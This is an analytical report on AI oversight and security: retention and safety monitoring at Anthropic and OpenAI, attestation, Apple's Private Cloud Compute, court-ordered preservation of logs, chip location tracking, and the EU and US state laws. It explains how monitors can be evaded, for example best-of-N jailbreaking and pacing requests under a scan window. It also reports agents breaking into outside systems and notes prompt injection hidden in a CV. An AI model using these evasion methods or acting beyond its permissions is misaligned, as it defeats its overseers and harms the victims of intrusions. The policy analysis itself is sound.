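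Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its automatic safety checks and may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Its arrangement also doesn't cover some features, such as file uploads. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report.

Apart from these exceptions, investigators have no records to read. When Anthropic discovered that its contractors' chats had bypassed its filters for months, it could search all of them for misuse because the transcripts still existed, which they would not have under zero retention.

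The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but some attacks show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Someone using a stolen account is also hard to spot because each request may look ordinary by itself.

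On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be kept for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention for older models. Only a few approved reviewers could read the conversations, normally after an automatic system had flagged them, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. In August the company called the rule "essential" for detecting attacks that span multiple requests and admitted that it could hurt the business, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

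Many regulated companies accepted the reason for the retention rule but still could not use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that they objected to having Anthropic's staff review their conversations, not to review itself. On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise and, until it was ready, let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, which is hard to reconcile with calling retention essential.

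### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), moves the stored conversations from Anthropic's computers to storage that the customer controls. Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November. If a customer turns on all the options, the system works like this:

1. An employee or an AI agent sends a request. Anthropic's model answers it, and automatic checks examine the request by itself, as they do for other customers.
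2. The system writes an encrypted record to the customer's cloud storage, and Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copy. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The customer holds the encryption key.
3. The customer keeps the record for 30 days. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks, as Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports.
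4. If a scan finds something suspicious, the system creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents, which include the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff can't open the transcripts.

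EFS restores much of the automatic observation lost under zero retention. It should work well when the customer is a victim, for example when a thief has stolen an employee's credentials or an agent has started attacking other computers. In these cases the customer wants to know what happened, and its staff understand the company's normal activity better than Anthropic does.

Relying on the customer to investigate alerts is a weaker safeguard when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A company that used Claude to break into a competitor's systems would receive the alert about its own attack and write the report on it. Anthropic could close the account because of the alert, but it would have to decide without reading the evidence or rely on what the company chose to tell it.

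Even an honest customer may have trouble investigating an alert. Exame reports that the customer's own staff cannot directly read the encrypted records either. This protects employees' conversations from curious colleagues, but the security team presumably has to find the flagged conversation in the company's other records. If the company kept no other copy, the alert may be impossible to check.

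Anthropic promises customers who manage their own encryption keys that every operation it performs with a key will appear in their cloud provider's audit logs, so they can monitor how Anthropic uses the key. Customers can also revoke a key, which, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, makes the data it protects permanently inaccessible. This lets a customer shut out an intruder, but a customer guilty of wrongdoing could also use it to destroy evidence.

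Anthropic has also not disclosed how long a period its scans would cover, as Help Net Security noted in September. Records are kept for 30 days, but each scan may cover less than that. Suppose a scan raises an alert when it finds 20 related requests, and an attacker needs to send 100. If each scan covers one day, the attacker can send 19 a day and finish on the sixth day. If it covers 30 days, the attacker has to spread the same requests over about five months. Anthropic may have good reason to hide the exact figure from attackers, but without it customers can't judge how much protection they are getting.

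Outsiders also can't tell how many attacks the scans miss, or confirm that Anthropic deletes its temporary copies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. This shifts some of the trust the customer must place in Anthropic to Amazon or Google.

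OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, divides the work in a similar way. When it flags something, OpenAI learns only the category and severity, and can use these to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and may appeal by sharing conversations with OpenAI, which an innocent customer has good reason to do. But a guilty customer can share only the harmless parts. When OpenAI previewed the system in August, it gave few details on how it would handle false alarms, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse without looking at* pointed out.

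### Confidential computing and attestation

Keeping conversations on the customer's systems protects them after the model has answered, but while the model is working, the provider's computers normally hold the text in a form that somebody with enough access could read. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor runs the program in an isolated area and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it.

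OpenAI has begun a trial of this approach under the name Private Inference. iXBT reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the trial on 25 November and that only a small group of companies has access. OpenAI has given no date for a wider release.

The customer also needs a way to know that the isolated area exists and runs the right program. This is the purpose of attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software or hardware is running. In outline:

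1. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer placed inside it.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the customer's computer encrypts the request so that only that machine can read it.

If the provider secretly installed a version that copied every prompt, the fingerprint would change and the customer's computer wouldn't send anything. But as with the hash of a published model, a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the approved version is safe, so somebody has to inspect the software.

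Attestation also depends on the hardware, which is especially worrying when the adversary is the provider, because the provider has physical access to the servers. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from widely used confidential computing hardware. It required physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. Confidential computing still protects customers from a curious administrator or a remote hacker, but it is less reliable against a provider determined to cheat.

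### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple applied these ideas to AI in June 2024, when it announced Private Cloud Compute. An iPhone handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to Apple's servers, which run on Apple's own chips. The servers use the personal data in a request only to answer that request, then delete the data.

Apple's design rules out special ("privileged") access for the people who operate the system. In an ordinary data centre, engineers can log in remotely to inspect a faulty server. Apple removed remote login and general-purpose logging. Only certain logs and measurements, specified in advance and reviewed, can leave a server. An outside company also relays requests and hides users' internet addresses, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer a particular person's requests to a server the attacker has compromised.

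Apple lets outsiders check much of this. It publishes its servers' software images and records their fingerprints in a public, tamper-evident log. An iPhone sends requests only to servers that can prove they are running software recorded in that log. Apple also released the source code for some important components, gave researchers tools to run the system on their own Macs, and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Users still have to trust Apple to some extent because it designs the chips that the proof depends on, although it had an outside observer monitor part of its hardware checks.

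Private Cloud Compute and EFS have almost opposite strengths for observing. A researcher who has never been allowed into an Apple data centre can inspect the software that handles people's requests. But if someone used Apple's service to plan a crime last month, neither Apple nor the police could recover the conversation from its servers. With EFS, at least an encrypted record and possibly an alert would exist for 30 days. Customers hold these records, but they depend largely on Anthropic's description of the software that scans them.

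Apple can accept this loss more easily because a service that summarises messages and edits text gives criminals little help. Anthropic designed EFS for models that can break into other companies' computers, and such models could help criminals much more. How much a service should retain therefore depends on what its model can do as well as on how private the conversations are.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

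In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The Times and other news publishers wanted the logs as possible evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. They worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their conversations.

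On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally erased a deleted chat within 30 days. It now had to keep the deleted chats of free users and most paying subscribers, though these users had no part in the lawsuit.

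OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its promises to users. It said it would store the data separately and let only a small legal and security team see it. Some users tried to intervene, and one called the order a "mass surveillance program". Wang denied their requests, saying that preserving documents for a lawsuit is not surveillance. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order in June.

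The users' fear was reasonable even though nobody was watching them. Someone who had deleted a conversation about an illness or a divorce had good reason to think it was gone, but the order created a new store of the conversations people most wanted to remove. The publishers also had a fair point, because OpenAI was the defendant, and without the order its ordinary deletion schedule would have destroyed possible evidence against it.

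The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI had never stored conversations from the zero-retention customers, so it had nothing to preserve. A promise to delete stored conversations gives weaker protection, because a court can suspend the deletion before it happens.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve deleted chats. The company no longer had to save chats deleted after 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

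The dispute then moved from preserving conversations to disclosing them. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had proposed a random sample of 20 million. Once it had that sample, OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that identified the users.

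OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that were relevant. But conversations without a copied article can also be evidence, because a court deciding whether OpenAI's use was fair may want to know what share of ChatGPT's output is copied. A search designed by OpenAI would also have let the defendant decide what counted as relevant. In December, Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, noting that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

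The privacy protections were the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting who could see the material. They made casual snooping unlikely but couldn't guarantee anonymity, because someone who describes their job, town and illness in a chat may be recognisable without a name.

### What overseers can check without reading

In principle, the publishers could have answered part of their question without anyone reading the conversations. Both sides could have agreed on a program that counts long passages matching the publishers' articles, and run it in an attested environment that releases only the totals. OpenAI could not have secretly changed the program, and the publishers would have seen no private chats. But a count cannot show whether a particular answer replaced the original article or merely quoted it for criticism, so lawyers have to read the answer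 to argue that point.

Suppose a bank's AI agent breaks into another company's computers. The overseers' questions divide in the same way:

| Question | Can overseers answer it without the conversation? |
|---|---|
| Which software handled the request? | Yes, with attestation. |
| Did the safety check examine every request? | Yes, if experts can inspect the software and nothing can bypass the check. |
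| Did the check raise an alert, and when? | Yes, from a trustworthy record of alerts. |
| Was the alert correct? | Sometimes, if the victim's logs show the attack. |
| Did an employee order the attack, did planted text mislead the agent, or did the agent start it unprompted? | Usually not. |

The first three questions concern the provider's own conduct, and overseers who can inspect the software may answer them better than a regulator with thousands of transcripts. A transcript can show that a check worked once, but not that the provider applies it to everybody. For these questions, security against the provider is compatible with strict oversight and can even make it easier.

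The answer to the last question determines whether the employee, the bank or the model's developer should be held responsible for the attack. Hugging Face's logs showed what OpenAI's agents had done, but outside researchers needed the agents' transcripts to work out why. If the bank and the provider have both deleted their transcripts, a court may still hold the bank liable as the agent's operator. It would find it harder to decide whether the employee was to blame or the developer had sold a dangerous model.

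A limited retention period preserves some of this evidence, but only if someone looks in time. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that one of its agents had broken into the Australian health portal. If it had kept transcripts for only 30 days, and no automatic system had flagged the conversation earlier, the agent's reasoning would have been deleted before anyone looked for it. Longer retention would help in such cases, but it would also expose more records to theft and litigation. The bank can reduce that risk by keeping transcripts longer only for agents that can act on outside systems, and not for its employees' ordinary chats.

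## AI chips that report their location: governance features as security risks

Attestation gives a customer proof of what a provider's computer is running. Some US lawmakers want to use a similar proof to check on the owners of AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers buy them in countries where the sale is legal and ship them on. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, said in October that the authorities and the press had found only insignificant diversion, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The amount of smuggling is hard to establish because the US government has no routine way to see where a chip goes after the sale.

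### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed the Chip Security Act, which would enable exporters to show that their chips have not ended up in a prohibited country. Support grew in November because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US authorities are investigating over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the bill on 26 March.

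The Act is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably pass too.

The March version of the bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for Congress, lists on-site audits, legal statements by companies and location trackers as possible mechanisms, so the mechanism need not be inside the chip. Exporters would also have to tell the department when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. CBO expects the work to take ten extra staff and cost $12 million up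 to 2031.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares this text, which allows a year, with the original, which allowed 180 days. The department could also require stronger mechanisms later, but possibly not until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the relevant clauses.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

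### Measuring distance with time

Supporters of chip tracking favour a method based on response time. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has studied it, explains it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay.

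Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second. If the round trip takes t seconds, the signal has covered at most 200,000 × t km, and the chip can be no more than half that far away:

d ≤ 200,000 × t / 2.

For a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds, this gives 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delay.

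Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would take over 20 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out mainland China. A cautious official would allow for a smuggler with radio links, which carry signals at almost 300,000 km a second. Even then, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of Singapore, so it still can't be in mainland China.

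A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. This is the main advantage of timing replies over satellite navigation. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

Using several servers narrows the location. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles with a dozen or more servers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell which of two companies in the same city has the chip. If a data centre is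 close to a border, it could also be hard to tell which country the chip is in.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. If the chip in Malaysia takes 30 milliseconds to reply, someone may have moved it to China, or the connection may be congested. Because congestion varies, the server can repeat the test and use the shortest time. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the server can't distinguish a smuggled chip kept offline from a broken one.

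Verifying a chip's location does not require expensive equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world with good accuracy, and that Nvidia would only need to update the software built into its chips.

### Security against the owner

The timing shows only that something with the chip's secret key is near the server. If the owner could copy the key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. If the key cannot leave the chip, the computer in Kuala Lumpur has to forward each message to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, and the extra delay reveals that the chip is elsewhere. The server also has to include a new random number in every message and check that the reply contains it. Otherwise the owner could collect replies in advance and play them back from Kuala Lumpur.

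The servers need protection too. An intruder who controlled one could record false times, and someone who could edit the register of chips could give a smuggled chip the identity of a legitimate one.

Keeping the key inside the chip is the hardest requirement, because the adversary owns the chip and can take it apart. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract the key and defeat the check. The TEE.fail attack on confidential computing hardware makes this a realistic concern. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical peculiarities instead of a key. In small tests, their method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but they have not shown that it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips.

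Governance does depend on security in this case, much as Gentile's "cannot" requires. A US official who relies on a chip to report its own location needs the chip to resist tampering by its owner. If the owner can forge the report, it is worthless as evidence against the owner, even if it works well for honest customers.

The protection can be useful without being perfect. Suppose a technician needs one working day to extract a key. Extracting the keys from 450,000 chips over two years, at 250 working days a year, would require 900 technicians. A small group could still smuggle a few hundred chips, but large-scale smuggling would become expensive and hard to hide. This reasoning fails if somebody finds a flaw that lets a program copy the keys automatically.

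Officials can also check in person, which does not require a secure key. If 100 of a data centre's 1,000 chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 30 chosen at random has about a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. But travelling to data centres around the world is expensive. CSET found that timing checks are more cost-effective than inspections, and recommended combining them with a small number of inspections. Rehman points out that the Act requires only "periodic" inspections, so owners may have time to prepare, for example by borrowing chips for the day if they know the date.

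### Chips that never move

Chinese companies can rent time on advanced chips in other countries instead of importing them. A location check on a rented chip in Malaysia would correctly show that the chip is there. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China gets two-fifths of its AI computing power through rental, so even perfect location checks would miss a large share of it.

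A Commerce Department rule issued in November limits how much computing power providers may rent to Chinese companies. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. To comply with the rental limit, a provider has to know who its customers are and who controls them. Anthropic had the same problem in June, when the government ordered it to exclude foreigners.

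### Nvidia's own tracking software

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia has not given a start date.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, which reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's service. Customers can use the results to show US inspectors where their chips are. For its two newest generations of chips, Nvidia adds a cryptographic check that the chips are genuine. The service also takes signal delays into account, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*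 (2026).

The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but smugglers would not have volunteered for it, so that figure does not measure how well it catches them. Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits. The software runs on a server the customer administers, so a dishonest customer may be able to tamper with the data it sends. Older chips without the cryptographic check are presumably the easiest to misreport.

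### "A gift to hackers"

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post against building controls into AI chips. He wrote that backdoors and kill switches, which let an outsider get into a chip or turn it off, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that any such control is a single point of failure, because whoever captures it can control every chip that has it. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

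Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in a chip it sold there. But the security argument is a good one, because the government cannot ensure that nobody else finds a secret weakness built for its use.

Supporters of the Act reply that reporting a chip's location is different from shutting it down. The Act would only help locate smuggled chips, although the plans Foster described in spring 2025 included possibly preventing them from starting, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that a timing check can confirm where a chip is without sending any other data. The CAIS Action Fund points out that under the Act, the exporting companies would hold the location data and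 notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Reber's post and the CAIS Action Fund both discuss the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the police to listen. The CAIS Action Fund is right that a location check gives nobody a key to private messages. But Clipper's best-known flaw is still relevant, because the main danger for location checks is also that the device's owner will defeat them. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that Clipper users could forge the data the police needed for listening, and so keep the encryption while escaping the surveillance.

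The reply therefore answers most of Reber's objection to kill switches, but some risk remains because any code that answers outside messages can contain a bug that lets an attacker in. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* (2026) argues that attaching the Act to the defence bill has inhibited debate about it. More debate would be especially useful on how much data the trackers should collect. The timing check needs almost none, whereas Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia data on how customers' chips are set up and performing. Reber defended monitoring software on the grounds that customers chose to use it, but Nvidia's foreign neocloud customers will no longer have that choice.

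### Salt Typhoon

The best-known recent evidence for Reber's worry comes from telephone networks. Since 1994 US law has required phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to a suspect's calls. In 2024 investigators discovered that hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom US officials link to China, had broken into several of these companies. The FBI and CISA announced that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The hackers had also intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

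The government had required the wiretap systems to watch criminals and spies. A foreign intelligence service with access to the list of targets can learn which of its agents the FBI has noticed. A month later, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which a phone company cannot read and so cannot tap for the police.

The case is weaker evidence that the wiretap systems let the hackers in. Public accounts describe ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and routers with known flaws. Phone companies also keep call records for billing, so the hackers could have stolen those without any wiretap law. The intrusion shows that a governance feature can make a breach more damaging by gathering sensitive information or powers in one place.

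An intruder who intercepted a chip's response to a timing check would learn little, because it contains no conversation. A central database of chip locations is a closer parallel. The Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could help enforce a future treaty, but a foreign military or a thief who obtained it could also use it to find the most valuable data centres.

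### From reporting to permission

The difference between reporting and shutdown may not last. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before going online. A smuggled chip without a licence would be useless, even if nobody knew where it was.

The effect on honest owners would depend on how long the licences last. Suppose each lasts 30 days, with the expiry dates spread evenly over the month. The government could stop a smuggled chip within 30 days by refusing to renew its licence. If an attacker disabled the licensing server for three days, about a tenth of all chips would stop working, including those of hospitals and banks. With one-day licences, the government could stop a smuggled chip within a day, but the same attack would stop every chip. Anyone who stole the key that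 signs the licences could also approve smuggled chips.

| Built-in control | What it lets an overseer do | What someone who captured it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Timing check | Rule out distant locations | Hide smuggled chips, or cast suspicion on honest owners |
| Central monitoring service | See where customers' chips are and how they are set up | Map those customers' data centres |
| Operating licence | Stop a chip from working | Shut down many data centres at once |

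A built-in control makes a chip less secure for its owner when it gives outsiders information or power that the owner cannot withhold. A timing check adds little risk if it is simple enough to test thoroughly and sends no other data. An operating licence adds a lot, because the owner cannot use the chip whenever the licensing system fails or the government refuses permission. A Malaysian data centre may reasonably consider the US government an adversary, and even a perfectly protected licence makes the data centre less secure against that government.

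For the US government, whose policy is to keep the chips out of China, the same controls make the chips more secure against smugglers. The owner's interests sometimes match the government's. The 2025 text of the US Congress bill *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) suggests that chips with reliable tracking could qualify for larger and faster shipments. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses controls on how many chips an owner can connect, which regulators could use to limit the size of a training system. These controls could also help protect model weights from theft, so an owner worried about theft might want them even if no law required them.

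## The EU AI Act and US state laws: security as one duty among several

An operating licence for chips would make the hardware enforce a government's rule, but most AI laws rely on regulators and courts. These laws require companies to secure their AI, but also to keep records, arrange human oversight or report serious incidents. A company that neglects security still has to meet its other duties, and regulators can punish it for the neglect. Legislators in the EU and three US states have in effect rejected Gentile's claim that AI "cannot" be governed unless it is secured, though they have not always given regulators the means to find out what an insecure company did.

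### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Many of its rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring staff or AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training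 and authority.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers cybersecurity, along with accuracy and robustness. In the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, high-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", and the protection must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the provider broke the law. The duty mainly concerns outsiders. A deployer that edits its own log would not normally count as an unauthorised third party, and Article 12 does not require a tamper-evident log, so a regulator might never detect the change.

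None of these duties applies yet. EU legislators postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

A separate duty does apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could harm society widely. Article 55 requires these developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. They must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The July changes did not change the enforcement date for these rules, according to ComplexDiscovery.

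| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with full enforcement by the Commission's AI Office from 2 August 2026 |
| Logging, oversight and cybersecurity of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

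Some high-risk systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a provider sold a system before the new date, the duties apply only once the provider significantly changes the design, and until then it can keep selling new copies. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption could discourage a provider from redesigning an old system, even if the redesign would make it more secure.

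The July regulation also lets a high-risk system satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. This provision covers only cybersecurity, so the provider must still build in logging and human oversight.

### A hiring system that wrongly rejects applicants

Suppose a haulage company buys a new system in 2028 to score job applications. The system marks people down for gaps in their employment, and so rejects many qualified women who have taken time off to raise children. On 10 January it rejects Marta. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that hiring software is a stand-alone high-risk system, so all the duties above apply.

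The provider must have technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements and, under Article 18, must keep it for ten years after the system goes on sale. The system must also keep logs, but the Act is vague about what they should contain. Article 12 requires them to cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, it also lists minimum contents, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for hiring software, so its logs may not be enough to verify human oversight. They might show that the system scored an application but not whether a recruiter looked at it before the company rejected the applicant.

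After 10 July, the provider and the employer may be free to delete the logs of Marta's application. Discrimination can often be seen only by comparing many decisions, and an investigator reviewing a full year of rejections might find half the logs deleted. Six months is a minimum, and the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that hiring needs longer. But data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

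The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, can demand the records from both companies. A public body that enforces equality law can obtain documents through that authority, and it keeps any power it already has to ask the companies directly. If the provider also developed the general-purpose model inside the system, the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider instead of the national authority. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and order the provider to retain data, but such an order can't restore data the provider has already deleted.

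Marta has weaker rights. The employer must tell her that it uses the system, and under Article 86 she can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. She can complain to the regulator and use data protection law to request the personal data the employer holds about her. But the logging rules give her no right to see the logs.

The Act gives the authorities a lot to do even though nobody has attacked the system. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the current Act). If the employer realises that the system has led to unlawful discrimination, it must immediately inform the provider and then the regulator. The employer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates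 a risk to people's rights.

Now suppose that an intruder had altered the system, and that this was why it rejected Marta. The employer would still have to monitor the system, keep its logs and report the incident, but three things would change:

- The regulator would also have to decide whether the provider's security had been appropriate.
- If the intruder had seen applicants' personal data, the employer would usually have 72 hours after learning of it to notify the data protection authority.
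- If the intruder could also have edited the logs, they would be poor evidence of whether the rejections came from the attack or from the original design.

The last change damages accountability the most. A provider that had sold a discriminatory system could blame the intruder, and the regulator might be unable to disprove the claim. The regulator could still test a clean copy of the system on applications like Marta's, so a compromised log would make the case harder to decide but wouldn't necessarily end it.

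A rival applicant could also mount a milder attack by hiding an instruction in a CV. The European Commission's *Article 15* includes inputs designed to fool a model among the attacks to guard against. Since nobody can completely prevent prompt injection, a duty to be immune to it would have banned every hiring system that reads CVs with a language model. The EU asks for appropriate measures instead, so it can regulate these systems even though they are not perfectly secure.

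### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states regulate the developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible in those states, wherever it is based. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

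MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws nearly identical. The main differences are the deadlines and Illinois's audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
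| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Framework must cover protection of model weights | Same | Same |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The framework is a document explaining how the developer manages catastrophic risks. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by staff or outsiders.

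Illinois doesn't specify how strong that protection must be. It only requires a developer to describe its security and do what it described. If two developers can both withstand professional hackers but not criminal syndicates, the one that promised only that much complies with the law, while the one that also promised to withstand syndicates faces a penalty, even though its models are just as safe. A cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less. Publication partly counteracts this, because customers and journalists can compare the frameworks and ask why one promises so little.

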